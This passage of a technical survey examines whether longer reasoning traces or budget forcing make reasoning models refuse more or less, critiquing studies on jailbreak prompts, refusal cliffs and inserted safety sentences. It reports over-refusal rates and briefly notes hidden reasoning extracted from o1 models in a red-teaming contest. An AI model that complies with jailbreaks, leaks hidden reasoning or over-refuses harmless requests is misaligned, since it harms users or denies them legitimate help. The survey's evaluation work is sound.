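All seven comparisons show a change in the same direction. With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error for an unpaired difference is about three points, so in the first experiment the rises for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are well outside it and the rise for Qwen3-14B is barely outside it. These results are compatible with the flat curve because the prompts and graders differ, the thinking switch covers a part of the range that the sweep omits, and a rise smaller than about six points would be hard to detect with 450 unpaired requests.

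In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model had recognised the request as harmful early in its trace and then reasoned its way to answering anyway. In all five models for which they broke down these cases, the most common justification was that a warning would make the answer acceptable.

However, *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", points out that switching thinking on changes the template around the user's message as well as adding tokens. It therefore treats off and on as two modes and draws conclusions about the amount of reasoning only from token limits. By that standard, the table shows that Qwen3 is less safe in thinking mode than in its other mode, but not how much of the gap comes from the reasoning itself.

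*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) plots trace length against harmfulness for Qwen3, R1-derived and closed models, and reports that harmful answers tend to follow longer traces. This finding shares the previous one's weakness as evidence about budgets. A model that is going to comply has to plan an answer, which takes tokens, so the compliance may cause the longer trace. Budget forcing excludes this explanation because every request gets the same number of tokens, and under budget forcing the refusal rate stayed flat.

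### Grading the trace instead of the answer

For their second measurement, Wu and colleagues ignored the final answer and checked whether the trace contained harmful material. They report that the models' scores on SORRY-Bench dropped "by 20%–40%" as the budget grew, a pattern they call an inverse scaling law. They don't make clear whether they mean percentage points or a relative decline, but the difference is small for a model that starts high. From 90%, a drop in points would leave between 50% and 70%, and a relative drop between 54% and 72%.

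The direction of this result was predictable, and only the size of the drop is informative. Under budget forcing, a model writes the first 100 tokens of a trace in the same way whether the budget is 100 or 16,000, so the longer trace contains everything in the shorter one plus another 15,900 tokens. If one harmful passage is enough to fail a trace, a larger budget can add failures but can't remove any.

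Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe. With thinking off, a response has no trace to judge, as with the empty thinking blocks of Jiang and colleagues. Switching thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points by this count, and by 1.7 to 9.1 points when only answers were counted.

Whether the trace should count depends on who can read it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the whole trace, and a usable recipe there does as much damage as one in the answer. Hiding the trace gives only partial protection. Wu and colleagues cite a red-teaming competition in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. They concede that the trace score matters less for injected instructions, since the attacker usually wants to change the final output.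 It still matters when a model can call tools while it reasons, because a bad call does harm before the model answers. When they simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of attacks with a budget of 100 tokens but about 87% with 8,000.

### The chance of at least one harmful token

Wu and colleagues support the inverse scaling law with a short piece of probability. Suppose that each new token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that one token is harmless is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *L* tokens are harmless is at most (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *L* times. Hence

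$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful token}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With *p* at one in 10,000, the bound is 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000. It is very sensitive to *p*, which nobody has measured:

| Risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |

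The algebra is correct, but the assumption is much stronger than it looks. The risk must be at least *p* at every point of every possible trace, including traces in which the model has already concluded that it will refuse and is working out how to phrase the refusal. If the risk falls to zero in those traces, *p* must be zero and the formula guarantees nothing.

Suppose instead that 70% of a model's traces reach a refusal within the first 100 tokens and never reverse it, while the other 30% eventually include something harmful. As the budget grows, the share of traces with harmful content rises to 30% and stays there.

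The measurements allow a rough check of whether every token carries the same risk for every request. If it did, the share of clean traces at 16,000 tokens would equal the share at 100 tokens raised to the power of 160. A model with 99% clean traces at the smallest budget would have 20% at the largest, and one that started at 95% would have almost none. A decline of 20 to 40 points fits this rule only if more than 99.6% of traces are clean at 100 tokens, or if most already contain harm at that length and none is clean by the end. Both are possible, but a mixture of safe and unsafe traces is a simpler explanation for a decline of that size.

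Other evidence also suggests that the risk depends on what has already happened in the trace. Ri and colleagues' finding that the final outcome settles early is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of going wrong, although it does not concern the content of the trace. Mao and colleagues place most failures at the stage where the model weighs a risk it has already noticed. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of 1,018 traces from four reasoning models given jailbreak prompts, labels 39,229 of 56,931 sentences as harmful, an average of 39 out of 56 per trace. Rare, independent accidents would not produce such a high share. Once one of these models starts to help, it apparently goes on helping for many sentences, though the share would also be high if the benchmark over-represented traces in which the attack had worked.

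The idea of a harmful token fits tasks like guarding a password, where a single appearance of the password is the whole harm and every extra token is another chance to leak it. It fits instructions for a crime less well, because they need many tokens in a sensible order and their words also appear in refusals. By the same formula, a long trace is almost certain to contain the word "illegal" or a sentence that recommends refusing, but the formula does not predict which passage will determine the answer.

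Wu and colleagues described the inverse scaling law as "intuitively motivated" in the preprint abstract and "theoretically motivated" in the conference version. The earlier wording was more accurate. Their experiment also departs from the formula in a way that could make long traces look worse. Without budget forcing, a model would end many of these traces soon after settling on a refusal, and the risk would end there. Budget forcing makes the model continue, so some of the harmful material at 16,000 tokens may exist only because of it.

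## Cutting reasoning short and forcing it to continue

Wu and colleagues forced every trace to the requested length and found that the refusal curve was flat. But when an evaluator closes the thinking block at 500 tokens, the model may have to answer from a summary of the request and half an argument, whereas a trace that the model finishes at that length usually contains a conclusion.

The effect of a cut on safety therefore depends on the order of the model's reasoning. If a model works out what the user wants before evaluating whether to help, an early cut keeps the plan but removes the objection, so harmful compliance rises. In a model that checks the request against its rules first, the same cut keeps the objection and removes any later rationale for ignoring it. Neither result shows how the model behaves when it ends its reasoning early without being cut off.

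### Separating the cut from the inserted words

Forcing a model to stop or continue reasoning usually inserts text as well as changing the reasoning's length. Few refusals start under the heading "Final Answer:", so inserting that phrase may make the model more likely to comply, while inserting "Wait" may make it less likely to do whatever it was about to do.

The control for this is to insert the same text at the natural end of the trace. To test "Final Answer:", the evaluator lets the model finish reasoning, adds the phrase and collects the answer. To test "Wait", the evaluator adds the word to a finished trace and closes the thinking block at once, so that no further reasoning follows. These invented refusal rates show how the control works:

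| Trace | Inserted text | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural length | None | 80% |
| Natural length | "Final Answer:" | 72% |
| Cut at 20% of its length | "Final Answer:" | 65% |

The middle row shows that the phrase alone lowers the rate by eight points, so cutting the reasoning accounts for the other seven points of the 15-point fall. Without that row, an evaluator would attribute the whole fall to the missing reasoning.

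### Eight answers from every cut

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on cutting reasoning short. They tested four open models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The 2,500 harmful prompts were 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS about threats to national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections designed to provoke wrongful refusals.

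The study used difficult harmful prompts because the better-behaved models rarely complied with easier ones, which made changes hard to measure. With reasoning left at its natural length, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5% and refused 44.9%.

Four classifiers graded only the final answer, not the trace. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers labelled it one, so a two-two split counted as compliance. This rule slightly favours compliance on both sets of prompts, but it does so at every length.

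For each prompt, the model wrote eight independent traces. The researchers cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its natural length and sampled eight final answers from each cut, for a total of 320 answers per prompt. At the 20% cut, a 300-token trace keeps its first 60 tokens and a 3,000-token trace keeps its first 600. Every prompt therefore contributes to every point on the curve, whereas a fixed limit of 500 tokens would shorten only the longer trace. But the 20% point can't be located until the trace has finished, so the results don't correspond to any budget that an evaluator could request in advance.

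This design largely avoids the problem of inserted words, because Ri and colleagues describe no added phrase such as "Final Answer:" and a finished trace has a closing marker anyway. The 100% cut can therefore serve as the control for earlier cuts, although an early cut may still fall mid-sentence.

### Continuation variance

To measure how firmly a partial trace fixes the outcome, the researchers took the share *q* of its eight answers that were refusals and calculated

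$$\text{Continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4q_m(1-q_m)\right]$$

where *m* runs over the sampled traces. A trace scores 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Seven refusals and one compliance give 0.44.

Answers that came from tossing a fair coin would average 0.875 instead of 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The share *q* then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4 divided by 8, or 1/32. The average of *q*² is the squared mean plus the variance, 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, so

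$$4\left(\mathbb{E}[q]-\mathbb{E}[q^2]\right)=4\left(\tfrac{16}{32}-\tfrac{9}{32}\right)=0.875$$

All four models scored below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and their scores fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that most of the trace continues in a direction set at its start.

However, an average of 0.2 can arise in different ways. Every trace might have a 6% chance of the less likely outcome, or 23% of traces might still be equally likely to end either way while the rest are completely fixed. In the second case, reasoning after the 20% point could matter a great deal for that 23%.

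The fair coin is also a weak baseline because Qwen3-8B complies with most prompts of both kinds, so its answers would usually agree even if the trace had no influence. If each answer were an independent draw at the model's overall compliance rate for that kind of prompt, the score would be about 0.29. A result below 0.2 is much less impressive against that baseline than against the fair coin's 0.875.

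Two cuts can both have low scores and still lead to different answers. For example, a trace that yields eight refusals at 20% and eight compliances at 100% scores zero both times. A direct check would count the traces whose majority answer differs between the two cuts.

In a second analysis, Ri and colleagues sampled 500 prompts, had the models write four traces for each, and asked three commercial language models to label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces swung at least once between refusal and compliance. The researchers then cut the trace before and after each swing and sampled 100 answers from each point. For 71% to 92% of the swings, they found no statistically significant change in the answers, so later reasoning can change the outcome but seldom does. About three-quarters of the swings occurred when at least 95% of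 the answers already went one way. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction that the text suggested.

Whether the model will refuse can often be predicted before the first visible sentence. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was between 76% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The first token itself was a poor predictor, so the information was in the internal state. But even at 88%, the classifier is wrong on about one prompt in eight, and predicting the outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning plays no part in it.

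### Letting the model write the rest

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) provide a better baseline in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by measuring how much answers vary before and after fixing the trace. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five traces and five answers from each trace, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

| Model | Average spread across all of a prompt's answers | Average spread among answers from one trace |
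|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop in spread, measured as a standard deviation, comes from the smaller sample, because five answers tend to vary less than 25, especially if one outcome is rare. But sample size can't explain the results for the most striking prompts. When asked for instructions in identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B always complied fully after two of its five traces and always refused after the other three, so the trace, not the prompt alone, determined the outcome.

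To find where this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after successive sentences. Ten times from each cut, they let the model finish its reasoning and then answer. This avoids both abrupt endings and inserted text. It shows how far into a trace the outcome can still change, but not what effect a shorter trace would have.

They did this on 32 prompts per model, chosen because different traces for the same prompt led to opposite outcomes. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually settled within the first few sentences, and often after the first. In gpt-oss-20b, it settled gradually over the whole trace. Ri and colleagues found early settling in gpt-oss-20b too, but they averaged over all their prompts, including those where the model almost always does the same thing. That average could show early settling even if the outcome settles late on the few prompts where it could go either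 way.

### Past the natural end

Ri and colleagues also compared no thinking with natural thinking, using 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The majority answer stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts. On the rest, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, while gpt-oss-20b complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. A more lenient measure, which counts any shift in a prompt's refusal rate, gave similar results, though Phi-4-reasoning was a mild exception.

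The intermediate cuts followed the same trend. As the researchers kept more of the trace, most of the models became more compliant with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b again became less compliant.

The researchers then made the models keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, this time without adding "Wait". They set the probability of the marker that closes the reasoning to zero and sampled from the remaining tokens until the extra budget ran out. This produced little further change in harmful compliance or over-refusal.

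Blocking the marker can make the model more likely to write "Wait" itself, even though the evaluator has avoided inserting it. If a model gives the marker a probability of 95% and "Wait" 2%, blocking the marker raises the probability of "Wait" to 40%. Even so, the result fits the flat curve that Wu and colleagues obtained by inserting "Wait". Two ways of prolonging a trace gave similar results on different prompts, which makes it less likely that the flatness comes from one particular word.

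### What a short sentence can do

The inserted words can matter much more when they mention safety. Ri and colleagues tested a defence that starts each reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first." and lets the model write the rest.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, no sentence | With sentence | Harmless prompts refused, no sentence | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
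| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

Inserting a five-word sentence as a defence lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's harmful compliance by 40 points but more than doubled its over-refusal rate. Another defence inserted a reminder up to three times per trace, beginning with "Wait" and asking whether the request might be harmful. It lowered the model's harmful compliance to 32.5% and raised its over-refusal rate to 44.9%. If an evaluator used either sentence to lengthen traces, harmful compliance would fall steeply as the traces grew, but the added length would have little to do with it. A bare "Wait" is a weaker hint because it doesn't mention harm, so these figures show how large the effect of inserted text can be, not how large it was in earlier experiments.

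Text with no mention of safety can also have a large effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on the identity-theft request and had the model continue from each one 15 times. One sentence presented the crime as something the model itself was trying to work out, and the average compliance score was 0.98. Another described someone asking about it, and the score was 0.00. The same two sentences gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores of 1.00 and 0.13. The LessThink setting in *SAFECHAIN* might therefore have produced a very different safety score with another sentence.

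### Cutting that raised refusals

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) found that cutting reasoning short can make poorly aligned models safer. The researchers removed progressively more of the reasoning trace, inserted the closing marker and made the model answer directly, and refusals rose.

To investigate an abrupt change at the end of the trace, they trained a classifier to estimate at every token, from a model's internal state, how likely it was to refuse. In the poorly aligned models, the estimate rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. They call this pattern a refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the trace made the cliff smaller.

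Yin and colleagues infer that the models' tendency to refuse lasts for most of the trace and that something suppresses it at the end. In support, they found that disabling 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

The classifier may have learned to detect a harmful subject as well as an intention to refuse, because the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and the other answers came from ordinary conversations. A high estimate in the middle of a trace might then mean only that the model had detected the harm. The rise in refusals after reasoning is cut short does not depend on the classifier, because it is based on the answers themselves.

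This does not necessarily contradict the claim that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of a trace, because that claim is based on continuation variance, which measures whether answers from the same cut agree, not whether the refusal rate differs between cuts. The two experiments mostly agree on the refusal rate, as three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested tended to comply less when they were given less of their trace.

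Their internal measurements are also compatible. Ri and colleagues found that the internal states of traces heading for refusal and for compliance were easy to tell apart at the start, harder in the middle and easier again at the end. This pattern would be expected if the internal states of both kinds of trace represent the harm in the middle and only those heading for compliance then show the cliff. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model in which Yin and colleagues studied the cliff.

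The remaining disagreement is about how often later reasoning changes the answer. If the cliff reverses a settled intention to refuse, many traces should yield refusals when cut at 20% and compliance at full length, whereas few should if the opening already determines the answer. Counting those reversals in one poorly aligned model would decide between the two accounts. The count should include harmless requests, because a cut may make a model refuse more of everything without making it better at recognising harm.

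### Longer traces and lower accuracy

Forced extension can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested it on three R1-distilled models, using "Wait" up to 20 times to extend any response that ended before a budget of 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with forcing on two years of a mathematics competition, a set of difficult science questions and a set of programming problems.

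| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on every test, while the largest stayed about level or gained slightly. Repeatedly forcing the smallest model to continue on AIME 2024 lengthened its average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell steadily as the traces grew. Aghajohari and colleagues were comparing budget forcing with their own method, so they had some interest in budget forcing doing poorly. But each figure averages 128 samples per problem, and the losses on the competition problems are too large to be sampling noise.

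In one example of these losses, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B correctly solved a geometry problem in 9,287 tokens, with the answer 113. It kept that answer through two forced continuations. After the third, it reconsidered parts of the problem it had already solved, reached a contradiction and changed its answer to 15.

The same process could change a refusal rate without making the model's judgement better or worse. Suppose each "Wait" turns 5% of intended refusals into compliance and 5% of intended compliance into refusals. After ten interruptions, a model that started with an 80% refusal rate would be at about 60%, and one that started at 20% would be at about 40%. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that long reasoning harms safe models and helps unsafe ones, because it had only made both less consistent.

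Doubt that works equally in both directions could explain some of the gains from MoreThink in *SAFECHAIN*, such as the smallest model's gain on StrongREJECT, where it started far below 50% safe responses. It can't explain the gain of the largest model, which started above 50% and rose further, because such doubt would never move a rate further from 50%. Closing the reasoning block immediately after "Wait" would help show whether the word or the extra reasoning favoured refusal in the largest model.

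## Requested budgets and the tokens models actually use

Budget forcing fixes the length of a reasoning trace, but evaluators of commercial models can only request a token limit or an effort level. If they plot refusals against the requested setting, the horizontal axis may correspond only weakly to how much the model reasoned.

The clearest record of the gap between requested and used tokens comes from an experiment on decision biases rather than refusals. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 management scenarios to seven language models, four of them reasoning models. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant detail that tends to sway people, such as an arbitrary number before an estimate. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and sampled each combination ten times. Kraishan made all 12,350 calls through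 OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, and logged the reasoning tokens used in each call. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 | Change from 1,024 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 | +42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 | +4% |
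| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 | +9% |

Raising the ceiling on reasoning eightfold made Claude Haiku 4.5 reason 42% longer and hardly changed how long the other three models reasoned. Kraishan found no reliable decline in bias with longer reasoning in any model, but limited that conclusion to the reasoning lengths the models actually produced.

A refusal experiment run this way could easily miss a real effect. If each doubling of the reasoning lowered a model's refusal rate by five percentage points, an evaluator who raised the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, which is three doublings, would expect a fall of 15 points. With the token counts in the table, the rate would fall by about 2.5 points for Claude and by less than one point for the others. A test with 450 requests, like Wu and colleagues', has an unpaired margin of about six points, so all four curves would look flat.

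### Why the ceilings had so little effect

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within every ceiling and never came close to the two larger ones. When allowed 8,192 tokens, it used 620 on average. Cut-offs therefore can't explain the small rise from 575 to 620 tokens. The rise could be chance, or the model may reason a little longer when given a larger budget, which would fit Anthropic's description of its thinking budget as a target. The 1,024 ceiling may have shortened some traces, but Kraishan doesn't report how many reached it.

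The requested token ceiling probably never reached GPT-5.1. Kraishan, citing the gateway's documentation, says that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so the gateway converts a token ceiling into one. GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens at all three positive ceilings, and Kraishan concludes that the three requests had become a single setting. Token counts alone can't confirm this, because the gateway might have sent three different levels and the scenarios might have been so simple that the model reasoned equally briefly at each. Recording the level the gateway sent would show which explanation is right.

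DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token reasoning ceiling on 79% of calls, and Qwen3 did on 52%. Reasoning cannot be turned off in either model, and both averaged more than 1,000 tokens even at a ceiling of zero. An evaluator who labelled those answers "no reasoning" would be comparing them with answers whose traces were only slightly longer. Kraishan excluded them and used related models without reasoning for the zero point, which changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning.

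An evaluator can avoid the gateway's conversion by setting the effort level directly, and can enforce a limit on an open-weight model by running it locally with budget forcing. A ceiling the model never reaches is harder to fix. Anthropic's minimum thinking budget was 1,024 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used less than half of that on average at that setting, so the evaluator would need prompts that require longer reasoning.

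### Asking for a length in the prompt

Requests in the prompt can change the length of the reasoning more, but still by much less than the evaluator asks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) told two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under a stated number of tokens while solving school mathematics problems.

| Requested tokens | Qwen3-8B, tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens used |
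|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Quadrupling the requested budget lengthened the traces by 70% in the smaller model and 42% in the larger one. Verma is right that the request did not control the length of the reasoning, but goes too far in adding that asking for more left the length unchanged. Accuracy stayed roughly level, between 89% and 92% for Qwen3-8B and 94% and 97% for the other model.

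The averages don't show how often the model exceeded its limit. Qwen3-8B averaged 735 tokens under a limit of 1,024 but still exceeded that limit on 15.7% of problems, and it exceeded a limit of 256 on 82.5%. *BudgetThinker* (2025) therefore uses two measures of adherence: the share of responses that finish within the budget, and how much of the budget those responses use. An evaluator needs both, because a model that always stopped after ten tokens would stay within a budget of 1,000, but its refusals would not show how 1,000 tokens of reasoning affect refusal.

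DeepSeek-R1 responds even less to such requests. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave it competition mathematics problems with targets ranging from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and asked it to stay within 100 tokens of the target. R1 used about 8,000 tokens whatever the target. Its responses grew by about 20% when the target went from 1,000 to 2,000, and by only another 5% when it went from 2,000 to 32,000. The researchers found only one trace that mentioned the budget. They consider these results unsurprising because R1's training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, but not keeping to a length.

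In Kraishan's scenarios, R1 averaged about 1,600 tokens. The length of its reasoning therefore varied roughly fivefold with the kind of task, while changing the requested number of tokens altered it by a few per cent in one experiment and about a quarter in the other.

A very small requested budget can produce more text than a moderate one. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a word problem to GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model but can write out its steps when asked. It wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues saw a similar rebound on a selection of college mathematics problems. They suggest that the model does not follow a budget it cannot meet and returns to longer reasoning.

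This effect can put the points of a safety curve in the wrong order. Suppose the refusal rate rises steadily as the model uses more tokens, from 70% at 86 tokens to 75% at 157 and 80% at 258. An evaluator who plots these rates by requested budget, from the tightest limit to no limit, gets 75%, 70% and 80%, which looks non-monotonic.

### Long reasoning as cause and symptom

Because requested budgets are a poor guide to the number of tokens models actually use, Kraishan recommends that studies report the actual number for every condition. Plotting the safety score against that number can be misleading, since a difficult or confusing prompt can cause both a long trace and a bad answer, as may have happened with o1's longest traces.

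Studies of mathematical reasoning have the same problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generates 16 traces for every question and controls for the question, so that hard questions don't distort the comparison. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each trace's length with the average length of correct traces for the same question. In that study, length mattered mostly on questions the model sometimes got right. Accuracy on these peaked near or slightly below the average length and fell on either side. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and low on the hardest. Refusals may follow a similar pattern. If a model always refuses some prompts and always answers others, neither group can show an effect of length, and in a test made up mostly of such prompts the refusal rate will look flat across lengths.

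Even traces for the same question can differ in more than length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in ordinary traces from Qwen3-4B, because the longer traces often came from attempts that had run into difficulty. When the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used, the correlation was about zero.

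Kraishan also removed differences between scenarios by calculating a separate slope of bias against tokens actually used for each scenario. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the requested budget still explained much of the variation in length within a scenario, mainly through the step from no reasoning to some. For R1 and Qwen3, the requested budget affected length so little that much of the remaining variation was probably chance. For those two models, a second analysis that also draws partly on differences between scenarios gave slopes of the opposite sign from the first. None of these four slopes was statistically significant, so we can conclude little from the data about how longer reasoning affects bias in R1 or Qwen3.

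On harmful requests, whether the model refuses can determine the length of its reasoning trace, since planning a harmful answer can take more tokens than refusing. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the first sentence of the trace. The predictive signal was weak through most of the user's prompt and rose sharply near its end. The model's processing of the request could therefore affect both the outcome and the length before any visible reasoning begins. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that the content of the trace still matters.

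### Token counts on harmful prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, measured how long Qwen3-1.7B reasoned about harmful prompts. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, in plain and disguised forms, and from StrataSword, a set of jailbreaks with three levels of complexity. They also labelled whether each sentence in the traces related to safety. The table lists the prompt sets from the shortest average trace to the longest.

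| Prompts | Average reasoning tokens | Attack success rate | Safety-related share of trace, refusals | Safety-related share of trace, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 9% | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 34% | 36.8% | 17.6% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 36% | 41.9% | 18.7% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 743 | 50% | 27.9% | 15.7% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 58% | 24.8% | 6.4% |

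The attack success rate rises at every step as the traces get longer, but the researchers varied the prompts, not the budget. A more complicated jailbreak could both take longer to work through and be more likely to succeed. Plotted without the first column, the data would misleadingly look like strong evidence that reasoning makes the model less safe.

Wei and colleagues conclude instead from the last two columns that models need more safety reasoning to resist complex attacks. However, the share of safety-related text is partly a result of whether the model refuses. Suppose a model always uses 150 tokens to consider the risk. If it then refuses and the whole trace is 300 tokens long, the share is 50%. If it goes on to plan a harmful answer and the trace reaches 1,000 tokens, the share is 15%.

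These averages combine refusals with successful attacks, so they don't show directly whether refusals are shorter. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that in safety-training data Qwen3 and R1-distilled models generated for themselves, responses to harmful prompts were consistently shorter than responses to harmless ones. This evidence is indirect because the comparison is between different prompts and the data were made for training rather than for measuring refusals.

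If refusals are shorter, the average length will change whenever the refusal rate does. Suppose a refusal takes 200 reasoning tokens and a harmful answer takes 1,000. A model that refuses 80% of requests will average 360 tokens, and one that refuses 50% will average 600, which is two-thirds higher only because the model complies more often.

Because refusals are short, a tight output cap also mostly affects harmful answers. With a cap of 800 tokens on reasoning and answer together, the model that refuses 80% of requests could finish its brief refusals but would run out of space before writing any harmful answer. A grader that treats empty answers as safe would report an attack success rate of 0%. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the rate would rise to 20%, and the evaluator might conclude that longer reasoning had made the model less safe.

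### Using the request as an instrument

Grouping answers by requested setting gives a fair comparison if every prompt runs at every setting, because each group then has the same prompts. However, it measures the effect of changing the setting, which will be small if the setting barely changes the reasoning. Grouping answers by tokens used covers larger differences in length, but it mixes the effect of length with the effects of different prompts and attempts.

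Statisticians can combine the two using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the supposed cause and has no other connection to the outcome. Here the supposed cause is the number of tokens used, and the requested budget can serve as the instrument. In an invented example, an evaluator runs 500 blunt harmful prompts and 500 confusing ones, each at a low and a high requested budget.

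| Prompts | Tokens used, low request | Refusal rate, low request | Tokens used, high request | Refusal rate, high request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 blunt | 300 | 90% | 500 | 94% |
| 500 confusing | 1,100 | 50% | 1,500 | 58% |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 1,000 | 76% |

In both groups, every 100 extra tokens raise the refusal rate by two points. But an evaluator who fitted a straight line to all four pairs of token counts and refusal rates would wrongly conclude that every 100 extra tokens lower the refusal rate by about 3.5 points, because the confusing prompts have both longer traces and fewer refusals.

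The instrument uses only the change that the request produced. It divides the difference in refusal rate by the difference in tokens:

$$\frac{76-70}{1{,}000-700} = \frac{6 \text{ points}}{300 \text{ tokens}} = 2 \text{ points per 100 tokens}$$

This recovers the correct effect even if the evaluator doesn't know which prompts were confusing. The calculation can go wrong in several ways, though.

If changing the requested budget barely changes the number of tokens a model uses, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the refusal rate produce very large errors in the estimated effect. GPT-5.1 used two more tokens at a ceiling of 8,192 than at 1,024. If its refusal rate differed by one point between those settings by chance, the formula would give an effect of 50 points per 100 tokens.

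The estimate is also wrong if the request affects the answer in any way other than by changing how much the model reasons. Suppose the high setting uses the words "think carefully", and those words raise refusals by three points without any extra reasoning. The total difference becomes nine points, and the formula gives three points per 100 tokens instead of two. Effort levels can cause the same error because some of them also change how the model writes its answer.

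If a higher requested budget lengthens some traces and shortens others, the estimated effect of reasoning can have the wrong sign. Suppose the higher budget adds 400 tokens on half of the prompts, where each additional 100 tokens raise the refusal rate by one percentage point. On the other half, a very tight limit had made the model ramble, as Han and colleagues observed, so the higher budget removes 200 tokens, and each 100 tokens there raise the refusal rate by four points. The refusal rate rises by four points on the first half and falls by eight on the second. On average, traces are 100 tokens longer and the refusal rate is two points lower, so the formula gives a negative effect of reasoning on refusals, even though more reasoning increases refusals on every prompt.

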